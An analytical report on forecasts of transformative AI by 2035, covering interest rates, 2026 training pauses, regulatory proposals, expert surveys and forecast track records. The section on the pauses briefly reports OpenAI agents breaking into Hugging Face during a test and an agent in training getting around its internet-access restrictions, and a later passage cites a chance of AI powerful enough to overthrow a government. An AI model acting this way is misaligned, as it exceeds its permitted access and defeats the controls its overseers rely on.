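A transformation could have started by 2035 even if growth were still slow. Karnofsky's rough definition requires AI to set off a transition the size of the Industrial Revolution, but not to complete it. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output per person grew by only around half a percent a year between 1780 and 1830, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, so an economist at the time could easily have missed it.

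### What interest rates show

If investors expected explosive growth soon, long-term interest rates should be much higher. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer a higher return to attract savings. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023). The standard formula is

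*r* = *δ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *δ* is how much people prefer having money now to having it later, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *δ* at 1% and *θ* at 1, growth of 1% gives a rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money.

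In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2% above inflation. Suppose investors expected five years of ordinary growth, followed by a 50% chance of five years at 30% and a 50% chance of five more ordinary years. The ten-year rate should then have been about 6.8%, so bond investors as a group clearly did not think explosive growth was that likely.

A 10% chance would raise the rate only from 2% to about 2.8%. That increase would be hard to notice, since the same rate rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect a transformed economy by 2035, but they can't show whether investors give it no chance or a 10% chance.

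In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields tended to fall after developers released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If investors had seen the releases as signs of coming explosive growth, yields should have risen.

Investors could be wrong, and many may never have thought seriously about TAI. Interest rates also reflect expected consumption, so they are mainly evidence about TAI as defined by its impact.

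### The training pauses of 2026

In 2023, an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none did. A deliberate slowdown remained mostly a proposal from outside the leading companies until after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September, the company announced a broader pause in training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, acknowledges that the pause hurt its competitive position. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1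 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. But GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November, so users waited perhaps a month or two longer for a better model.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the delay, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. That is true for a company competing to release the best model, but six weeks is just over 1% of the nine years until 2035.

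### Amodei's proposals and the government's response

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' support, to limit unchecked progress, and eventually some coordination with China. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability, without halting training.

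His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would include a speed limit on recursive improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. According to Diario TI, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei did not suggest values for those thresholds. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company treats its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

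Enforcement would be hard because outsiders would have to know which model a company's researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could check, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given the evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

The US government has so far refused to restrain development. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China was also hostile, with the state-run *Global Times* describing the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the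 speed of progress.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a ban would probably need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. Another president could take a different view in the almost seven years that would remain through 2035, and a serious accident could change opinions sooner.

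### How much delay these measures could add

One company pausing on its own may not delay TAI at all. A competitor could build it first, and the leading companies' latest models score similarly on many tests. The paused company also keeps buying chips. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it has twice as much after six months and can make up part of the lost progress with a larger training run.

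A legal waiting period that covered every leading developer would slow progress more. The next table estimates how much progress it would prevent by the end of 2035, measured in months or years of progress at today's pace. The estimates assume that a much more capable model arrives every six months and that each one makes research 20% faster than it was with the previous model.

| Waiting period | If all work on the next model stops | If work continues with the previous model |
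|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 8 months | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| 90 days | 3 years | 8 months |

Amodei's proposal is closer to the last column, since people could keep working with older models. But the wait would slow recursive improvement far more during an intelligence explosion, when that improvement would be strongest. If a much better model arrived every month, a 90-day wait would leave researchers about three models behind, working at 58% of the speed they could otherwise reach. The wait would barely affect progress from compute scaling.

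If all the measures together delayed TAI by Amodei's "extra year or two", they would push it past 2035 only if it would otherwise have arrived in 2034 or 2035. On the earlier assumption that compute scaling gives TAI about a 5.5% chance of arriving in each year after 2030, a two-year delay would lower the chance of TAI by 2035 by about 11 percentage points. If TAI would otherwise arrive in 2028, it would take a delay of about eight years to push it past 2035.

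Only a much stricter policy could achieve that, such as an international agreement to stop training above some level of capability. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes an international effort of this kind. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* considers starting with domestic regulation, which would not have to wait for an agreement with China. Without that agreement, the delay would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were and how quickly they could catch up.

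## What do experts expect, and why do they disagree?

In the largest surveys, the typical AI researcher sees a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by some point in the 2040s. Several well-known forecasters now think it could happen within a year or two. Part of the gap comes from how the surveys word their questions and when researchers answered them. But people who use the same definition and data also disagree.

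### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) presents the newest survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the previous survey, from 2023. In both, researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people and, in a separate question, when every occupation would be automatable. The 2023 estimates assume that science continues without disruption.

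The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who make forecasts over three years. In a June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reported a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If most panelists do agree before 2100, the median date for that agreement is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

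Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026 its users put "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.

These sources report median dates, not probabilities for 2035. The last column of the table estimates those probabilities by assuming that the chance rises evenly from the survey date to the median date. The first row instead assumes an even rise from 10% in 2027, which the 2023 survey reports, to 50% in 2047.

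| Forecasters | Asked | Milestone | 50% date | Chance by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | about 26% |
| Same survey | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | under 10% |
| AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | about 31% |
| Same survey | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | about 7% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | about 16% |
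| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | at most 22% |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | well over 50% |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | over 50% |

The estimates could easily be off by five or ten points, and they are not estimates for TAI. An AI scientist could meet Karnofsky's definition without beating people at every task, so anyone who gives 31% to the third row should give TAI by 2035 a somewhat higher chance. The Metaculus questions might be easier to satisfy than TAI, in which case the chance of TAI should be lower than the Metaculus estimates.

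According to Portfolio, the median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys for when AI could do every task was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022, then fell to 2047 and 2042 in the next two surveys. Researchers' forecasts may well have moved further since December 2024, because they answered before almost all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 existed. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts answered in spring 2026 and still gave a later date, even though their milestone left out physical work, so old data doesn't fully explain the late medians.

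Revisions also don't always go in the same direction. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 about a similar milestone. The 170 who responded gave a median of 2040, which is earlier than any AI Impacts survey has found.

### How the definition moves the date

In the 2023 survey, the estimated chance of success by 2035 falls from about 26% to under 10% when the question is about occupations instead of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even when the milestone is the same, the way the question is asked can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can name a year and ask for the probability, or name a probability and ask for the year.

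The form of the question can also confuse the people who run the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report because of an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would later judge to be true. LEAP's AGI question has a similar form, so a panelist who expects AGI in 2034 but thinks colleagues will argue until 2040 about whether it has arrived should give the later date.

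Whether a forecast is about capability or impact makes a similar difference. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work less than three years after gaining that ability, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

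If the chances rise evenly between these points, he should put the probability that such AI exists by the end of 2035 at about 52%. If the delay between its arrival and its doing half of knowledge work doesn't depend on when it arrives, the chance that it is doing that much by then is only about 18%. The same person can therefore seem to have a short timeline or a long one, depending on which event is meant. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until a system exists, until it affects the physical world, and until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

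### What researchers think of the two mechanisms

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, about 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran the survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research.

Critics of short timelines often cite this figure, but it is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Respondents could have read "current approaches" differently, which matters a great deal because much of the progress since 2024 came from adding reasoning training and better memory to language models. Researchers who think an idea is missing can also expect it to be found soon.

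Playtech reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said current methods might be enough and 19.4% said they were enough. But 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to about 118%, at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it will be here by about 2031.

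Opinions on recursive improvement vary even more. In the same poll, 26.2% said AI that can improve itself with little human help already exists, 21.4% expected it within two years, and 35% expected it in three to 25 years. Some of the first group may have been thinking of AI that helps its developers, since METR found that even Anthropic's models still depended on people for the most important work.

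For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit, and five mentioned data. Some saw the compute limit as an engineering problem, others as a physical barrier.

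Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. A PhD student argued that because most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, a model that learns what is typical in training will not learn to recognise the exceptions.

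Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 took part, which is too few to show how common either view is. They found many of the participants by searching for papers on the subject or asking other participants for names, and they used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories.

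A year later, the divide between companies and universities looked less sharp. A September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and academics including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. The group expects AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, but give no probability of an intelligence explosion and no date for anything like TAI. They also note that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general.

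### Forecasts since METR's assessment

After METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had doubled, several people who study AI risk published much earlier dates. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, gave his view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and in three talks, which Mowshowitz calls his Hinton lectures in *AI #196*. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will build AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel summarises this as a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

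Mowshowitz notes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The new evidence changed Christiano's dates far more than his account of how an intelligence explosion would work.

Ajeya Cotra is more guarded. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She is describing a simple extrapolation, and may well put less weight on it than the quotation suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group's forecasts appeared earlier, now says the intelligence explosion will unfortunately happen in 2027 after all.

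Patel has changed his mind the most. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn on the job like a person. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his new prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, a much harder standard at an earlier date.

Mowshowitz thinks some of these people are overreacting. He would be surprised but not shocked if AI were still not close to taking over AI research by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He also argues that METR's assessment should not have changed anyone's mind so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about their own progress for months.

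The forecast closest to the 2035 deadline comes from Dario Amodei, who said in an early 2026 interview that there is a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, or by early 2036 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). He thinks it will probably take only a few years. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's investments don't fully reflect this optimism. Amodei says this is because a company that buys compute for tenfold yearly growth could go bankrupt if the growth came slightly late.

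Ramez Naam, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have mostly argued against other people's dates instead of offering their own. Their objections affect the case for TAI by 2035 in different ways. If LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, TAI has to come from another approach. Naam's evidence that agents lag on real work mainly implies that TAI will take longer. Marcus's complaint about reliability could imply a new approach or just a delay, depending on how quickly developers fix the problem.

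Much of the argument in November 2026 was about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027, but people who doubted that did not necessarily expect a long timeline. If Christiano's one-year scenario took eight years, TAI would still arrive by 2035. Mother Jones describes critics who expect AI to surpass people in many fields and possibly transform society, but without a runaway explosion. That could also be a short timeline under the definition used here.

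### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and those of several groups against 18 months of results.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
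| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
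| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | Claimed in September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most other panelists, so the others missed by more. OpenAI says its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, but mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and checking it may take years. When Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given such progress a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

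Superforecasters and the public did worst in Todd's comparison, and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress before. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in the summer of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress later takes it from 10% to 20%, but people tend to expect 12%.

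The first reason also weakens his case. Most rows of the table depend on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are closer to one or two successful tests than to six. Todd's own results also show that forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. TAI is partly about such effects, so someone who was too pessimistic about benchmarks was not necessarily too pessimistic about TAI.

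Company leaders came out of the comparison fairly well. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that things they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's best-known miss roughly fits this pattern. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He now says this came true at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz considers the prediction clearly wrong because it was not true across the industry. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction.

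In October 2025, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, about 29 months ahead. If the work took three times as long as planned, like the slowest of the promises Todd describes, it would finish in early 2033. That is still before 2035, but delays of a few months on short forecasts may be a poor guide to delays on longer, vaguer ones.

Longer-range forecasts have often predicted advances far too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, yet hospitals still employ radiologists. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded that progress would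 look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

These failures count more against forecasts that infer a transformed society from a single trend than against forecasts of the trend itself, which have recently predicted slower progress than occurred. Nobody has a track record on the most important question, which is when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, since without them we can't check whether people who say "50% by 2035" are right about half the time.

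### Incentives and selection

Some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that AI companies benefit when investors believe enormous profits are close. Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at the leading companies, where they mostly talk to others who believe it. On the other hand, company researchers see unreleased models. One said that colleagues remember the objections people raised two and four years ago, which turned out to be false.

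The forecasters outside the companies are not a random sample either. Someone who thinks TAI is a century away has little reason to spend a career estimating its date, and most sceptics don't publish probabilities. Mother Jones points out that the community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, although it takes no money from the companies. When several members of this group shorten their timelines in the same month after reading the same assessment, their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

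Academics have their own reasons to be skeptical. One told Field and colleagues that bringing up an intelligence explosion at a university can get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics are expected to be critical, so a researcher who has no criticism seems not to know enough. AI fell short of its promises for decades, so doubt has usually been safer for a researcher's reputation. LeCun has a more direct interest, because his company is selling an alternative to language models.

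Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking thousands of people, but only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. People with strong views on AI's future may still have been more likely to answer. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. If company researchers do have shorter timelines, the surveys give dates somewhat later than the field as a whole expects.

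Both sides have biases, which is a reason to give more weight to their arguments than to how many people hold each view. We can't tell from these biases which side is wrong, or by how much.

### The disagreements that matter most

Experts who argue about AI often agree about the present but disagree about causes and the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews into their premises. The two sides of the debate over whether AI threatens human existence rarely disputed current facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agreed about the current state of the technology but not about how fast it would become more capable. The study covered arguments about risk, not dates, but disagreements about dates probably follow the same pattern.

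One important dispute in the debate about short timelines is about the present, and concerns whether benchmark scores reflect how well AI does real work. A constant gap between the two would delay the forecast arrival of transformative AI by only about two years, but if the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, the delay could be more than a decade. Revenue may help settle this. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, and a sustained slowdown in revenue growth while benchmark scores kept rising would support Naam.

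Compute for experiments matters about as much. If labour is a poor substitute for compute, automated research adds only a few months of progress by 2035. At the other extreme, Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the returns to research, *r*, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. If the pace rose by the same percentage every month, those 18 months would bring nearly six years of progress at today's rate.

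Alexander calls the course of recursive improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his forecast. He thinks it could fizzle out completely for lack of compute or "go vertical", and that nobody knows which. Anyone with a confident view about 2027, in either direction, is implicitly confident about this question too, although the only attempt to measure it directly gave two contradictory answers.

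The choice of historical comparison may explain more of the disagreement than any single fact about AI. Fisher and Severini give the example of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology eventually levels off but thinks a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Someone who agrees will see the move from pretraining to reinforcement learning as the latest case of a new technology taking over, while a sceptic will think that pretraining has levelled off and that reinforcement learning will too.

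Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success from a record of failures, shows how much the comparison matters. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have worked on AI for about 70 years without producing transformative AI, so the rule gives an 11% chance over the next nine years.

However, most of those years had very little research by today's standards. If we count research effort instead of years, and the next nine years include as much effort as the previous 70, the same rule gives about 50%. A field's total effort doubles in nine years if its yearly effort has been growing by about 8%, and AI research has recently grown much faster than that. The rule leaves out everything we know about current systems, so neither figure is a serious forecast. But two people could start from 11%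 and 50%, and they would then end up with very different timelines after seeing the same evidence.
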